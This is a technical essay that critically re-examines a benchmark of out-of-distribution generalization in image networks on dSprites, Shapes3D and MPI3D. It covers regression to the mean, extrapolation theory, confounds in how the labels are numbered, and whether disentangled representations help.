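On MPI3D, camera height, background colour and object colour each have only one extrapolated value, and a correlation is undefined if the true value never varies. A single correlation for the whole image set must therefore combine several factors or use only the arm positions. Combining factors can by itself produce a negative correlation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the extrapolated camera height is 1.0 and the nearest familiar height is 0.5, while the extrapolated arm positions run from 0.92 to 1.0 and the nearest familiar position is 0.90. A model that always predicted the nearest familiar value would be furthest below the truth where the truth is highest, and its correlation with the truth over all images with one unfamiliar value would be about −0.6.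 The predictions of two such models would correlate perfectly with each other.

This does not work for Shapes3D or dSprites, but both have circular factors, hue in Shapes3D and rotation in dSprites. A dSprites heart that has nearly completed a full turn looks like one that has not turned at all. A model that judges by resemblance will predict low values for the highest hues and rotations. CelebGlow has no circular factors, and its three extrapolated factors have the same scale and the same missing levels, which may be why it is the exception.

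The correlations are therefore good evidence that the models share a general tendency, but weaker evidence that they make the same mistake on the same image.

### Towards the mean

To measure the direction of the errors, Schott and colleagues compare two distances from the mean. For image i and factor j,

r = |f(xⁱ)ⱼ − ȳⱼ| / |yⁱⱼ − ȳⱼ|

Here f(xⁱ)ⱼ is the prediction, yⁱⱼ is the true value and ȳⱼ is the factor's mean in training. On MPI3D the mean horizontal position in training is 17.5, so if the true position is 39 and the model predicts 30, r = 12.5 / 21.5 ≈ 0.58. r is 0 if the model predicts the mean, 1 if the prediction is perfect, and more than 1 if it overshoots.

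For the supervised and pretrained networks, most values lie between 0 and 1 on all four image sets. Schott and colleagues conclude that the models regress towards the training mean instead of extrapolating.

The ratio can't show how far they regress, because a model that stops at the edge of its training range also scores below 1:

| Factor on MPI3D | True value | Training mean | Nearest familiar value | r if the model predicts the nearest familiar value |
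|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 36 | 17.5 | 35 | 0.95 |
| Horizontal position | 39 | 17.5 | 35 | 0.81 |
| Object colour | 5 | 2 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Camera height | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 |

A ratio of 0.33 could thus mean that the model's prediction has moved most of the way back to the mean, or that the model has predicted the closest value in its training data. These produce very different scores. On positions 36 to 39, predicting the closest training value gives an R² of 0.94, while predicting the mean gives −2.0.

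The ratio also doesn't show which side of the mean a prediction falls on. The training mean on Shapes3D is 3.5, so a model that labels pink (9) as red (0) gets r = 3.5 / 5.5 ≈ 0.64, even though its prediction is on the opposite side of the mean from the true value. The safest reading is that the models rarely predict values farther from the mean than the true one.

### Does a ReLU network continue in a straight line?

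Most of the networks in the benchmark use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A ReLU network computes a function made of straight pieces joined at corners, so beyond the last corner it continues in a straight line.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that a network's predictions become nearly linear along any direction from the origin almost as soon as the input leaves the training range. Their theorem covers an idealised two-layer network that is infinitely wide and trained in tiny steps on squared error. As the input tv moves outwards along a direction v, a further step of length h changes the output by an amount that approaches βh, where β is a constant for that direction. The error in the slope shrinks in proportion to 1/t. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths,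 a straight line fitted the predictions outside the training range with an R² above 0.99.

With suitable training data, such a network can extrapolate a linear relation, but it can't follow a quadratic or a cosine beyond that data. Horizontal position looks like a good candidate for this, since it increases in equal steps. If a network had an internal signal proportional to position and continued it in a straight line, r would be close to 1. If it got the slope wrong, r should fall above 1 about as often as below. Schott and colleagues found few values above 1, so their networks did not do this.

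That doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about the network's input, a list of pixel values. Moving straight out from the origin means multiplying all the values by the same number, which brightens the picture. When a white heart moves to the right, different pixels turn white but their number hardly changes, so the new image is about as far from the origin as the old one. The theorem therefore hardly applies to changes in position.

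It is more relevant to colour, which changes the values of the same pixels. Schott and colleagues suggest that ReLU may be a helpful bias for interpolating colours on Shapes3D, but say it was not enough for extrapolation.

### Does the network fall back on a constant?

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, studied networks with high-dimensional inputs such as images. They found that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions often drift towards a constant. This constant is close to the best prediction that a network could make without looking at the input, meaning the number c that minimises the average training loss. For squared error,

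c = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N

which is the training mean. Schott and colleagues trained their supervised and pretrained networks on squared error, so for horizontal position on MPI3D the constant is 17.5.

Kang and colleagues tested the idea on eight datasets, with convolutional networks for images and a transformer for text. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell its inputs from the training inputs. The better the classifier could tell them apart, the closer the main network's predictions were to the constant.

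Kang and colleagues explain this by noting that a trained layer's weights respond mainly to a few directions, the ones that matter for the training inputs. The features of an unfamiliar input lie partly outside those directions, so the signal weakens from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the biases, the fixed numbers that each layer adds whatever the input. To check this, they computed the network's output with the signal at a late layer set to zero, and it was close to the constant.

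Reverting to a constant prediction fits the benchmark results better than continuing in a straight line does. It implies that predictions fall short of the true values. It also explains why different architectures make similar errors, since the constant depends on the labels and the loss, not on the network.

The idea that unfamiliar inputs weaken a network's features conflicts with the modularity result. If an unfamiliar position weakened all the features, every output should move towards its own mean, but the networks still predicted colour and shape well. A narrower version might fit, in which only the features that carry the unfamiliar factor weaken. Kang and colleagues did not test this, which would require measuring how strongly each factor's features respond when only one factor is unfamiliar, on images such as those in MPI3D.

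The extrapolation split also differs from Kang and colleagues' setting because all the labels of the unfamiliar factor lie outside the training range. They assume that the distribution of labels changes little, and warn that their measure of distance from the constant is informative only if the test sets have roughly the same labels.

They also report cases where predictions moved away from the constant. A network that estimates age from photographs of faces behaved as expected when they blurred the images but predicted higher ages when they added speckled noise. They suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. A network can therefore respond to an unfamiliar image as it would to a strong version of something familiar. A very large heart might have the same effect on a network that estimates size by counting white pixels.

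### Tests of these accounts since 2025

Whether a network continues a trend or levels off may depend on a detail of its design. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, studied layer normalization, a step that rescales the numbers in a layer to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In the same idealised limit that Xu and colleagues used, the average prediction for a new input x is a weighted sum of the training labels:

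f(x) = w₁(x)y₁ + … + w_N(x)y_N

The weights depend on how x relates to the training inputs. Ziomek and colleagues proved that without layer normalization, the prediction grows without limit for some training sets as x moves away from the training inputs. One normalization layer anywhere in the network keeps the prediction bounded for every training set.

They then trained small networks on a sine curve, a straight line and a parabola. Without layer normalization, the networks typically continued the trend at the edge of the data, as Xu and colleagues would expect. With layer normalization, the predictions quickly levelled off.

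The benchmark has one clear case of a network predicting values outside a factor's range. On MPI3D extrapolation, a network that kept every prediction between a factor's lowest and highest values could not score below about −4.6, even if it chose the wrong end every time. The coordinate-based network, which has no normalization layers, averaged −4.2, but the spread of its three runs implies that at least one scored below −5.8, so that run must have predicted values outside the range.

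Ziomek and colleagues also tried two practical problems. They trained networks on proteins with small surface areas and tested them on proteins with larger ones, and layer normalization raised R² from 0.31 to 0.50. Networks also estimated age from faces of an ethnic category missing from the training data, and those with layer normalization did better. The second result is weaker evidence here, because the ethnicity was unfamiliar but the ages were within the training range. Ziomek and colleagues note that a bounded prediction can still be wrong, for example if the true trend continues.

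Kang and colleagues found much the same weakening of features in image networks with no normalization, with batch normalization and with layer normalization. Ziomek and colleagues offer a partial explanation for the difference. When inputs have very many dimensions, most pairs of training inputs are almost at right angles to each other, so the condition that makes predictions grow uncontrollably is unlikely to hold.

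Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, similarly argue that both patterns occur, but in different kinds of network. Networks with few inputs, unrestricted outputs and no normalization diverge, while those with high-dimensional inputs, normalization or a restricted output tend to settle on a constant. The benchmark's networks take images, which are high-dimensional, but output unrestricted numbers, and the MLP, for one, has no normalization, so the rule gives no firm prediction for some of them.

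Rocha and colleagues also show that predictions can level off at a value different from the one at the edge of the training range. They trained a network with sigmoid units, whose outputs have an upper and a lower limit, on x² between −3 and 3. Outside that range, its predictions levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, well above the 9 at the edge.

Transformers that predict from tables of data may also fall back on a constant. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) studies networks that take a set of labelled examples as input along with the new case. The paper derives that if a case is so unusual that the network weights all the examples almost equally, the network gives the same prediction for every such case. This result applies to very distant inputs, though, and an arm one step outside its training range is not one.

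Image generators also tend towards what they saw in training. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) tested them on requests outside their training range. When asked for circles far from the centre, the models placed them closer to it than requested, and position errors grew as requests moved further outside the range.

Counting was less predictable. After training on pictures of two to seven objects, one model usually drew the right number when asked for one, eight or nine, but almost never left the picture empty when asked for zero. Another, trained with a different random seed, failed on every unfamiliar number except zero.

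## How much of the failure comes from the design of the test?

Schott and colleagues write that they do not split factors that have no natural order, but their list of withheld values includes two object colours and two background colours from MPI3D. A network can't work out which number stands for a colour it has never seen labelled, so some of the reported failure on MPI3D comes from the test itself.

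### Colours with arbitrary numbers

Schott and colleagues withhold object colour 3 and background colour 1 for interpolation, and object colour 5 and background colour 2 for extrapolation. The *Dataset Card for MPI3D-real*, published with a copy of the images on Hugging Face, lists the object colours as white (0), green (1), red (2), blue (3), brown (4) and olive (5), and the backgrounds as purple (0), sea green (1) and salmon (2). So models must predict the numbers for blue and sea green in the interpolation test, and for olive and salmon in the extrapolation test.

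No rule connects these colours to their numbers. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, which introduced MPI3D, gives brown the red, green and blue values (153, 76, 0). Brown is therefore a dark mixture of red, which is number 2, and green, which is number 1, yet brown is number 4. The Hugging Face card for a sister set with everyday objects, such as a croissant and a tennis ball, lists olive as 2 and red as 3, whereas in MPI3D olive comes after red.

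A network that has never seen olive will probably treat it as the familiar colour it most resembles. By straight-line distance between the published colour values, the closest is brown (166 units away), followed by white (186). The lighting and cameras alter the colours in the photographs, so the network could mistake olive for either one. Its output would be 4 for brown, which is one step off, or 0 for white, which is five steps off.

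The choice makes a large difference to the published score. Suppose that a network extrapolates perfectly on everything that it could possibly extrapolate, including camera height and both arm positions, and fails only on olive and salmon. Assuming again that the published score is a plain average over the seven factors, it would score as follows on the extrapolation test:

| Answers for the withheld colours | Average R² |
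|---|---|
| The nearest numbers (4 for olive, 1 for salmon) | 0.89 |
| The training means (2 for olive, 0.5 for salmon) | 0.67 |
| The farthest familiar numbers (0 for both) | 0.30 |

ResNet-50 scored 0.22 on this test. If it fell back on the training mean for the two colour factors, its average on the other five was about 0.38, which is still poor. If it mistook olive for white and salmon for purple, its average on the other five was about 0.89, and most of its apparent failure came from the numbering. We can't tell from the published average which of these happened. The second case probably overstates how well the network did, because Schott and colleagues found that camera height, which has a natural order, was one of the worst factors.

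The colour numbering also weakens the evidence that networks regress towards the training mean. Schott and colleagues measured regression with a ratio that is 0 when a network predicts the mean and 1 when it predicts correctly. For olive, every familiar colour number gives a ratio between 0 and 0.67, and for salmon, both familiar numbers give 0.33. On these two factors, a network that picks a familiar colour will always appear to regress.

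Interpolation has the opposite problem, because a network can get the right answer by accident. The training images show purple (0) and salmon (2) equally often, so their mean is 1, which is the number for sea green. A network that could not interpret sea green and predicted the mean instead would score perfectly on background colour. For blue, the training mean is 2.4 and the right answer is 3, so predicting the mean lowers the score very little.

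Even if a network always predicted the worst value it had seen in training, the two colour factors would lower its average score on the interpolation test by only about 0.21. ResNet-50 scored 0.29, which is 0.71 below a perfect score, so at least 0.5 of the shortfall must come from other factors, provided that its colour predictions stayed within the range of the labels.

The composition split doesn't have this problem, because on MPI3D the split depends only on the two arm positions, and every colour appears in training with its number. ResNet-50 scored 0.26 on this split too.

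Schott and colleagues could have avoided the difficulty by leaving the colours unsplit, as they did with shape. Or they could have asked for the red, green and blue values instead of a number from 0 to 5, so that an olive object would have a correct answer that a network could in principle read from the picture.

### Hues on a circle

The hue numbers in Shapes3D are ordered in a circle, so the last hue, pink, is next to the first, red. Tonnaer accordingly treats all three hue factors (floor, wall and object) as cyclic in a thesis that also tests models on withheld combinations.

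Withholding purple and pink therefore tests interpolation in colour, because the two hues lie between the familiar blue and red, but it also tests numerical extrapolation, because their hue values fall outside the training range.

Mistaking pink for red lowers a network's R² sharply. If a network predicts every familiar value correctly but labels purple as 7 (the nearby blue) and pink as 0 (red), its R² is about −0.43 on each of the three hues and averages about 0.28 over all six factors. A network that answered 7 for both colours would average about 0.96, although mistaking pink for blue makes less visual sense than mistaking it for red.

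Researchers usually avoid such jumps by having the network predict the sine and cosine of an angle, which change smoothly around the full circle. With those labels, withholding two hues would be an ordinary interpolation test, and nearly all the models in the benchmark pass the interpolation test on Shapes3D.

### Squares that look the same after a quarter turn

Rotation in dSprites is also circular, and the symmetry of squares and ellipses adds to the difficulty. A full turn has 40 rotations, so a square at rotation 25 looks practically the same as one at 5, 15 or 35, and an ellipse at 25 looks practically the same as one at 5.

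When different rotations of a shape look the same, a network trained on squared error does best by predicting the average of the possible answers. Its R² on rotation is then only about 0.06 for squares and about 0.25 for ellipses. Even if such a network predicted the rotation of hearts and the other four factors perfectly, its average R² on the random split would be about 0.89.

The OOD splits make the problem worse because they put some look-alikes in the training set and others in the test set. The extrapolation split withholds rotations 32 to 39. A square at rotation 35 therefore has a label that never appears in training, but the training set contains nearly identical pictures labelled 5, 15 and 25. A network that has learned those pictures well will predict about 15 and be wrong by half a turn, which gives an R² of about −2.0 on rotation for such images.

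On the composition split, most positions appear in training only with rotations 0 to 3. The test includes squares in those positions at rotations 10 to 13, 20 to 23 and 30 to 33, and ellipses at 20 to 23. These images look like training images but have different labels, and they make up about 15% of the test.

Schott and colleagues checked how much this ambiguity matters by repeating the experiment with rotations limited to 0 to 90 degrees, where every picture of a square has one correct answer. Most models then scored about 1.00 on the random split and between 0.98 and 1.00 on interpolation. On composition, CoordConv scored 0.991 and DenseNet 0.976. The best score on extrapolation was 0.784.

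So at least two networks can solve the composition test on dSprites without pretraining once the labels are unambiguous. CoordConv's success makes sense, since it receives the coordinates of each pixel and the test combines familiar rotations with unfamiliar positions. But limiting the range to 90 degrees also means that a network has to generalize to a much smaller range of rotations, which may explain some of the improvement.

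The extrapolation score is harder to attribute to the design of the test. If the check withheld the same sizes and positions as the main split, a network that read every familiar value exactly and answered with the nearest familiar value for the rest would score about 0.87. The best network scored less than that, though far more than the 0.1 to 0.2 expected from a network that fell back on the training mean. It could therefore have reached its score without predicting any size or position beyond those it had seen.

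### Would more tuning have helped?

Schott and colleagues tested whether the networks failed because their hyperparameters had not been adjusted for the task. Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. A search over these settings did not improve the mean extrapolation score.

The search covered only the plain CNN, the smallest of the convolutional networks, and its best settings may not suit a ResNet with 60 times as many weights. Poor settings could therefore still explain some of the failure of the other supervised networks.

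It is also unclear what a fair search would optimise. Researchers normally choose the settings that work best on held-back images similar to the training images. ResNet-50 scored 1.00 on the random split, so many settings would tie for the best score and the choice between them would be close to arbitrary. If researchers instead chose settings by their scores on the extrapolation test, they would be using the test as part of the training, and the result would no longer show how the network handles images it had not been prepared for. They could avoid this by holding out a second range, for example by training on sizes 1 to 3, choosing the settings that work best on size 4, and testing on sizes 5 and 6.

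Schott and colleagues also tried data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, and again found no improvement in mean extrapolation. This is not very surprising, because augmentation helps in ordinary image classification when the changes don't affect the label: a shifted or recoloured dog is still a dog. In this benchmark, the labels are factors such as position and colour, so shifting a heart or recolouring a wall changes the correct label. If the researchers corrected the labels, a shift to the right could produce exactly the positions that the test withholds, and the test would become a random split. Only alterations that leave all the factors unchanged, such as faint noise, are clearly legitimate, and they do not show the network any new sizes or positions.

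These checks make it unlikely that a simple oversight explains the plain CNN's failure to extrapolate. They are weaker evidence about composition on MPI3D, where every value appears in training and a better setting might lead a network to a more suitable internal representation.

### Photographs against renderings

Schott and colleagues ran the same splits on photographs and rendered images of the MPI3D scene, and scores dropped by similar amounts on both. This suggests that lens errors, sensor noise and uneven reflections are not the main cause of the poor scores on the photographs.

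That is good evidence against camera effects as the cause. It does not show whether the numbering is a cause, because the rendered and photographed versions share the same labels. In both, olive is colour 5, camera height has three values, and the composition split removes the same 72% of the space. One would expect similar drops if the failures came from the structure of the test, whether that structure is a reasonable challenge (the arm positions) or an unreasonable one (the colours).

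An earlier comparison also suggests that renderings are a fair substitute for photographs when the aim is to compare methods. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* covers 270 models, trained using six disentanglement methods, five settings and three random seeds on each of the three versions of MPI3D (crude renderings, realistic renderings and photographs). The methods behaved similarly relative to one another on each version. The method and settings of the best model on the realistic renderings beat a randomly chosen model on the photographs 72% of the time, and those of the best model on the crude renderings did so 78% of the time. However, the models' internal codes carried over poorly, so a model trained on renderings was not much use on photographs.

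MPI3D's pictures are small, but they contain enough information for a network, since ResNet-50 predicted all seven factors almost perfectly on the random split. People find some of the pictures harder to read. *Autoencoder for Synthetic to Real Generalization* leaves out the small objects because people can't always tell them apart reliably.

### Runs that collapsed

With only three runs for each supervised or pretrained network, one bad run can greatly change the average. The pretrained DenseNet scored 0.44 even on the random split of MPI3D, with a standard deviation of 0.79.

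The mean and standard deviation are enough to reconstruct roughly what happened, because R² can't exceed 1. If two runs scored 1.00, the third must have scored −0.68 to bring the mean down to 0.44. The standard deviation of those three scores is 0.79 when dividing by the number of runs. Dividing by one less than the number of runs allows somewhat different scores, but one run must still be well below zero. So the network probably learned the task almost perfectly in two runs and failed to learn it in the other, with no run scoring close to the mean.

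Such failures could easily distort comparisons between networks. If one run in ten collapses, the chance that at least one of three runs collapses is about 27%, and the affected network will look much worse for reasons unrelated to generalization. A median would be more informative, since a single extreme score has little effect on it. Researchers could also discard any run that does badly on held-back images from the training support, because a network that has not learned the task provides no evidence about whether learning it leads to generalization.

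Instability is a poor explanation for the main result, though. If training runs collapsed at random, they would do so as often on the random split as on the others, but ResNet-50 scored 1.00 on the random split and between 0.22 and 0.29 on all three OOD splits. The same pattern recurs across networks on MPI3D, so bad luck with seeds can't explain it. Seeds could explain small differences between two networks on the same split, so the exact ranking of the 17 approaches deserves little weight.

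### Other ways of dividing the same images

Schott and colleagues tested one version of each split, so their results can't show how performance changes with the amount of data withheld. Later researchers have mostly made their own splits from the same images.

*Improving Compositional Generalization Using Iterated Learning and Simplicial Embeddings* (2023) uses dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D but tests the network on only four factors in each. On dSprites these are shape, size and the two positions. Rotation still varies between images, but the network does not have to predict it, so the symmetry of the square does not lower the score. On MPI3D the four factors are object colour, object shape and the two arm positions. The score excludes camera height and background colour, the two three-level factors that lower it most under R². The paper also uses only 10 of the 32 positions on each axis of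 dSprites and 10 of the 40 on each axis of MPI3D. This leaves 9,000 images for dSprites, 8,000 for Shapes3D and 7,200 for MPI3D, counting training and test together.

In a thesis, Tonnaer withheld a square block of combinations from two simple datasets, each with two factors of 64 values, and enlarged the block in seven steps, from about 1.5% of the images to about 77%. The MPI3D composition split withholds 72%, which is close to the hard end of this range. The benchmark's single split can't show whether a network fails as soon as any block is missing or only when most of the combinations are, but testing several sizes would.

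*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) made a check of this kind on large pretrained models. It measures how well a model's internal representations can be built by adding one vector per factor value, the property that would allow a network to solve the composition split on MPI3D. The researchers repeated the measurement using different shares of the combinations to estimate the vectors. The score rose with the share and then levelled off, with a large jump only when nearly all the combinations were used, and the models ranked in the same order throughout. The researchers also reran dSprites with all 32 × 32 positions, and the vectors for different factors were still nearly orthogonal.

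This suggests that comparisons between models can still hold when a different split changes the scores. The evidence is indirect for the benchmark, because the paper measures the structure of the codes rather than the accuracy of predicted factors, and its models are much larger than those of 2021.

### What remains of the negative result

After these checks and calculations, the nine OOD tests on the three older sets stand as follows:

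| Set | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | Solved by nearly all models | Solved by nearly all models | Failure, but circular hues distort the score |
| dSprites | Solved by at least two networks once rotation is unambiguous | Solved by most models once rotation is unambiguous | Failure; best score 0.78 |
| MPI3D | Failure; no effect from colour numbers | Failure; colour numbers explain at most 0.21 of the loss | Failure, but colour numbers distort the score |

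The claim that no model succeeds in every setting is still true, but it is weaker than it looks. To pass the extrapolation test on MPI3D, a network would have to assign 5 to olive and 2 to salmon, and no training method could get it to learn those numbers from the other colours. The claim would therefore hold even if the benchmark had included a network that extrapolated every size and position perfectly.

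The MPI3D composition split is much better evidence. Every factor value appears in training, the arm positions have a real order, the pictures are readable, and the rendered version gives similar results. Some doubt remains because Schott and colleagues tuned only one network and withheld an unusually large part of the grid. Still, solving this split would overturn more of the 2021 result than raising the average extrapolation score by several tenths.

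## Do models trained to separate the factors do better?

A network that encoded the two arm positions separately could pass the composition split on MPI3D, because every position on each axis appears somewhere in training. Four of the 17 approaches that Schott and colleagues tested aim to learn this kind of encoding, called a disentangled representation. All four scored lower on this split than the plain CNN, which has the same encoder layers but learns directly from the labels.

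### How the four methods learn a code

All four methods train a network called the encoder, without labels, to turn an image into a code of ten numbers. They differ in which images they use and what they optimise.

β-VAE trains its encoder together with a decoder, the part that rebuilds the image. It maximises the following quantity, averaged over the training images:

E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

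Here z is the code, q(z|x) is the range of codes that the encoder assigns to image x, and p(z) is a fixed bell-shaped distribution with independent components. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's codes depart from p(z). A larger β therefore pushes the components harder towards independence and leaves less room in the code for detail about the image.

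Independence alone does not determine which components the model learns. Suppose two independent components follow the same bell curve, one encoding horizontal position and the other vertical position. Their sum and difference, suitably rescaled, are also independent bell curves, and a decoder could draw exactly the same pictures from them. Training on single unlabelled images therefore does not favour the code that separates the two positions. Schott and colleagues acknowledge that no method is guaranteed to find the true factors without extra assumptions or supervision.

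The other three methods get extra information from pairs of images. Ada-GVAE's pairs differ in one random factor. It estimates which components of the code changed between the two images and averages the rest, so that each component learns to stay constant when its factor does. SlowVAE and PCL use pairs that imitate neighbouring video frames. SlowVAE favours codes in which most components stay the same within a pair. PCL has no decoder and learns to tell real pairs from images paired at random.

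In theory, methods of this kind can recover the true factors. Schott and colleagues point out that the guarantees assume infinite data and cover only the training distribution, so they may not hold on the OOD splits.

Schott and colleagues then freeze the encoder and fit the readout, the small network that predicts factor values from the code, on every labelled image in the training set. The four methods use as many labels as the supervised networks, but the labels can no longer change the encoder.

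### The scores

The table gives R² on the MPI3D photographs. The last row gives the score a model would get by always predicting the training mean, assuming as before that the published score is a plain average over the seven factors.

| Method | Random | Composition | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.79 | −0.06 | 0.11 | −0.10 |
| Ada-GVAE | 0.65 | −0.03 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
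| SlowVAE | 0.89 | −0.17 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| PCL | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.22 | −0.04 |
| Plain CNN | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Always the training mean | 0.00 | −0.17 | 0.07 | −0.30 |

On composition and extrapolation, SlowVAE does no better than a model that ignores the image. β-VAE and Ada-GVAE do only slightly better than such a model on composition and interpolation. The average scores are near zero probably because some good predictions are offset by some very bad ones, not because the models ignored the image.

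Part of the problem already appears on the random split, where Ada-GVAE scores 0.65. A model that has learned nothing about a factor scores 0 on it, so 0.65 is equivalent to losing about two and a half of the seven factors completely. Ten numbers are enough to hold seven factors, but a decoder that must rebuild the whole picture reduces its error more by getting the background right than by getting a small object's shape right. PCL does not rebuild pictures, which may be why it lost the least.

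The four methods are more competitive on the simpler image sets. On Shapes3D, they score between 0.94 and 1.00 on composition, much like the other approaches. On dSprites, PCL has the best interpolation score of all 17 approaches (0.86) and SlowVAE has the best extrapolation score (0.67). Both leads are small, and SlowVAE's disappears when Schott and colleagues limit rotation to 90 degrees to remove the ambiguous squares. The plain CNN then scores 0.78 on extrapolation, and PCL and SlowVAE each score 0.77.

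### Does a better-separated code predict better?

Even if the four methods do badly on average, their better-separated codes might still do better than the rest. Schott and colleagues measured separation with the DCI disentanglement score, which is based on how much each component of the code contributes to predicting each factor. The score is 1 if every component helps predict only one factor and 0 if every component contributes equally to predicting all of them.

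The DCI score and the readout's R² had a Pearson correlation of 0.63, so differences in disentanglement account for about 40% of the variation in accuracy (0.63² ≈ 0.40). The correlation varied by image set and split, but it was statistically significant everywhere except on the composition split of Shapes3D, where nearly all the models did well and accuracy therefore varied little.

There are two reasons to be careful with the 0.63 correlation. It seems to pool several image sets, and factors that are easy to separate in a set may also be easy to predict. Schott and colleagues also computed the DCI score on test images as well as training images. If a code stops representing the factors reliably on the test images, both its DCI score and its accuracy go down, so the correlation may partly reflect a single failure that lowers both.

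Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) reached a more optimistic conclusion in a similarly designed study, *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*. They trained 1,080 models on simulated images of a robot scene and built predictors on the models' codes. They then tested these predictors on factor values missing from training and on real images. They call disentanglement a good predictor of OOD performance. Schott and colleagues describe the same relationship as a light correlation and say the two studies agree. Both descriptions can be right, because a measure can be useful for ranking models even when the best of them does badly.

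Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022), in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*, found no such benefit. They trained β-VAE and a variant, β-TCVAE, on a tenth of the images in dSprites and MPI3D. They fitted linear models to the frozen codes using only 100 to 1,000 labelled images, so that a powerful readout could not make up for a poor code. Increasing β usually raised the standard disentanglement scores but lowered accuracy on new combinations. In most cases the best setting was β = 0, which removes the penalty.

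Their test is much easier than the composition split. They chose the training images at random, so it corresponds to the benchmark's random split with a smaller training share. On MPI3D, about a third of test images would still have a training image that differs only by one step of the robot arm.

The two studies also vary different things. Schott and colleagues compare four methods, some of which use image pairs to separate factors. Xu, Niethammer and Raffel increase a penalty that separates the components but also reduces the information in the code. That loss of information could cancel any benefit from the separation.

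Xu, Niethammer and Raffel had more success with models that encode an image as a message of discrete symbols, like words, which a second network uses to rebuild the image. Features from the second network generalized better than β-VAE's, especially with few labels. However, a standard measure of how systematically such messages are composed did not predict accuracy well either.

The scores themselves may be at fault. Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, show that a common way of matching factors to components can assign the same component to two factors. Most scores also examine one component at a time and can miss information spread over several. Suppose an object is large exactly when two components have different values. Neither component alone says anything about size, but together they determine it, so size is mixed into a part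 of the code that looks unrelated to it. Mahon and colleagues propose a "knockout" test that catches this:

knockout score = accuracy with all components − accuracy without the factor's own component

If the code is disentangled, removing a factor's own component should destroy the information about that factor, so the difference before and after removal should be large. In tests by Mahon and colleagues, models generally classified unseen combinations poorly, but their performance correlated with most disentanglement scores, and most strongly with the new scores the paper introduced.

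### The control with the true factors

Schott and colleagues tested whether the readout caused the low scores by training the same kind of readout directly on the true factor values, so that it only had to copy its input to its output. In a second version, they flipped the signs of the inputs, because some of the methods are meant to recover the factors only up to order and sign. The readout scored at least 0.996 on all four splits of dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, including extrapolation.

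A readout can therefore extrapolate when given a perfect code. Copying is a linear task, so this fits the finding that ReLU networks extrapolate linearly beyond their training data.

Schott and colleagues acknowledge that the control leaves out codes that are separated but distorted. For example, a component might encode only horizontal position but grow with its square, so the readout would have to learn a curve and continue it beyond the training range. This distortion would do little harm on MPI3D, because a readout that continued in a straight line from position 35 would predict about 39.2 when the true position was 39. A component that stopped growing at position 35 would be much worse, because the readout would have nothing to extrapolate from.

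The control also supplies a correct code for images outside the training support. It therefore shows that a disentangled code would be enough for this task if the encoder produced one for the test images, but not that an encoder trained on part of the factor space can do so.

### What encoders do with new combinations

*The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (Montero, Ludwig and colleagues, 2021) studied this question just before the benchmark appeared, but its models had to rebuild images instead of predicting factor values. It compared a standard VAE and five versions of β-VAE and FactorVAE (which also penalizes dependence between components) on dSprites and Shapes3D, with three random seeds per model.

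They used two kinds of composition test. In the easier one, they divided each factor of dSprites into three ranges and withheld one of the 243 resulting combinations, such as small ellipses at certain angles in one corner of the picture. In the harder one, they withheld every image that combined two particular properties, such as all squares in the right half. The training images still included squares on the left and other shapes on the right, and the withheld images made up only about a sixth of the dataset.

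All the models passed the easier composition test and failed the harder one, no matter how disentangled their codes were. They also failed when Montero and colleagues withheld all positions beyond a cut-off. On the harder test, models with mixed codes tended to draw a blob in the right place, while those with more disentangled codes drew the most similar shape they had seen there, such as an ellipse instead of a square.

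A model that rebuilds an image can fail in two places, because the encoder may produce a wrong code or the decoder may draw a correct code badly. In 2022, Montero, Bowers and colleagues, in *Lost in Latent Space*, examined the codes to find out which happens. To get highly disentangled codes, they gave the model two images and a request, such as "take the shape from the second image". The model encodes both images and mixes the codes component by component:

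z_out = z₁ · (1 − c) + z₂ · c

Here c is close to 1 for the components to take from the second image and close to 0 for the others. This works only if each property has its own components, so the task pushes the model to separate the properties. Typical models scored above 0.95 out of 1 for alignment between components and factors.

Montero and colleagues then withheld squares on the right side of the image in dSprites, pill shapes in the blue and purple half of the colour range in Shapes3D, and cylinders in one half of the vertical range in MPI3D. The encoders put the withheld images in the wrong part of the code space. On dSprites and Shapes3D, the codes for these images overlapped with those of familiar combinations. On MPI3D, the codes shifted less but were more scattered, and they drifted further the more the values differed from those in training.

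The models usually got position or colour right and shape wrong, which suggests that some factors are easier to recombine than others. Montero and colleagues conclude that generalisation depends on how the factors combine to make the image, as well as on how much data is withheld. A shape and its position together determine the same pixels, whereas the colours of a floor and a wall affect different pixels.

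These results show that much of the problem is in the encoder, which supports the interpretation of the true-factor control above. The codes were disentangled on the training images but not on the test images.

### Correlated factors in training

The composition split gives these methods a further handicap. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data*, studied what happens when the factors are not independent in the training images. A VAE assumes that the components of its code are independent, which suits a complete image set, where the probability of a combination is the product of the probabilities of its factor values:

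p(c₁, …, cₙ) = p(c₁) × … × p(cₙ)

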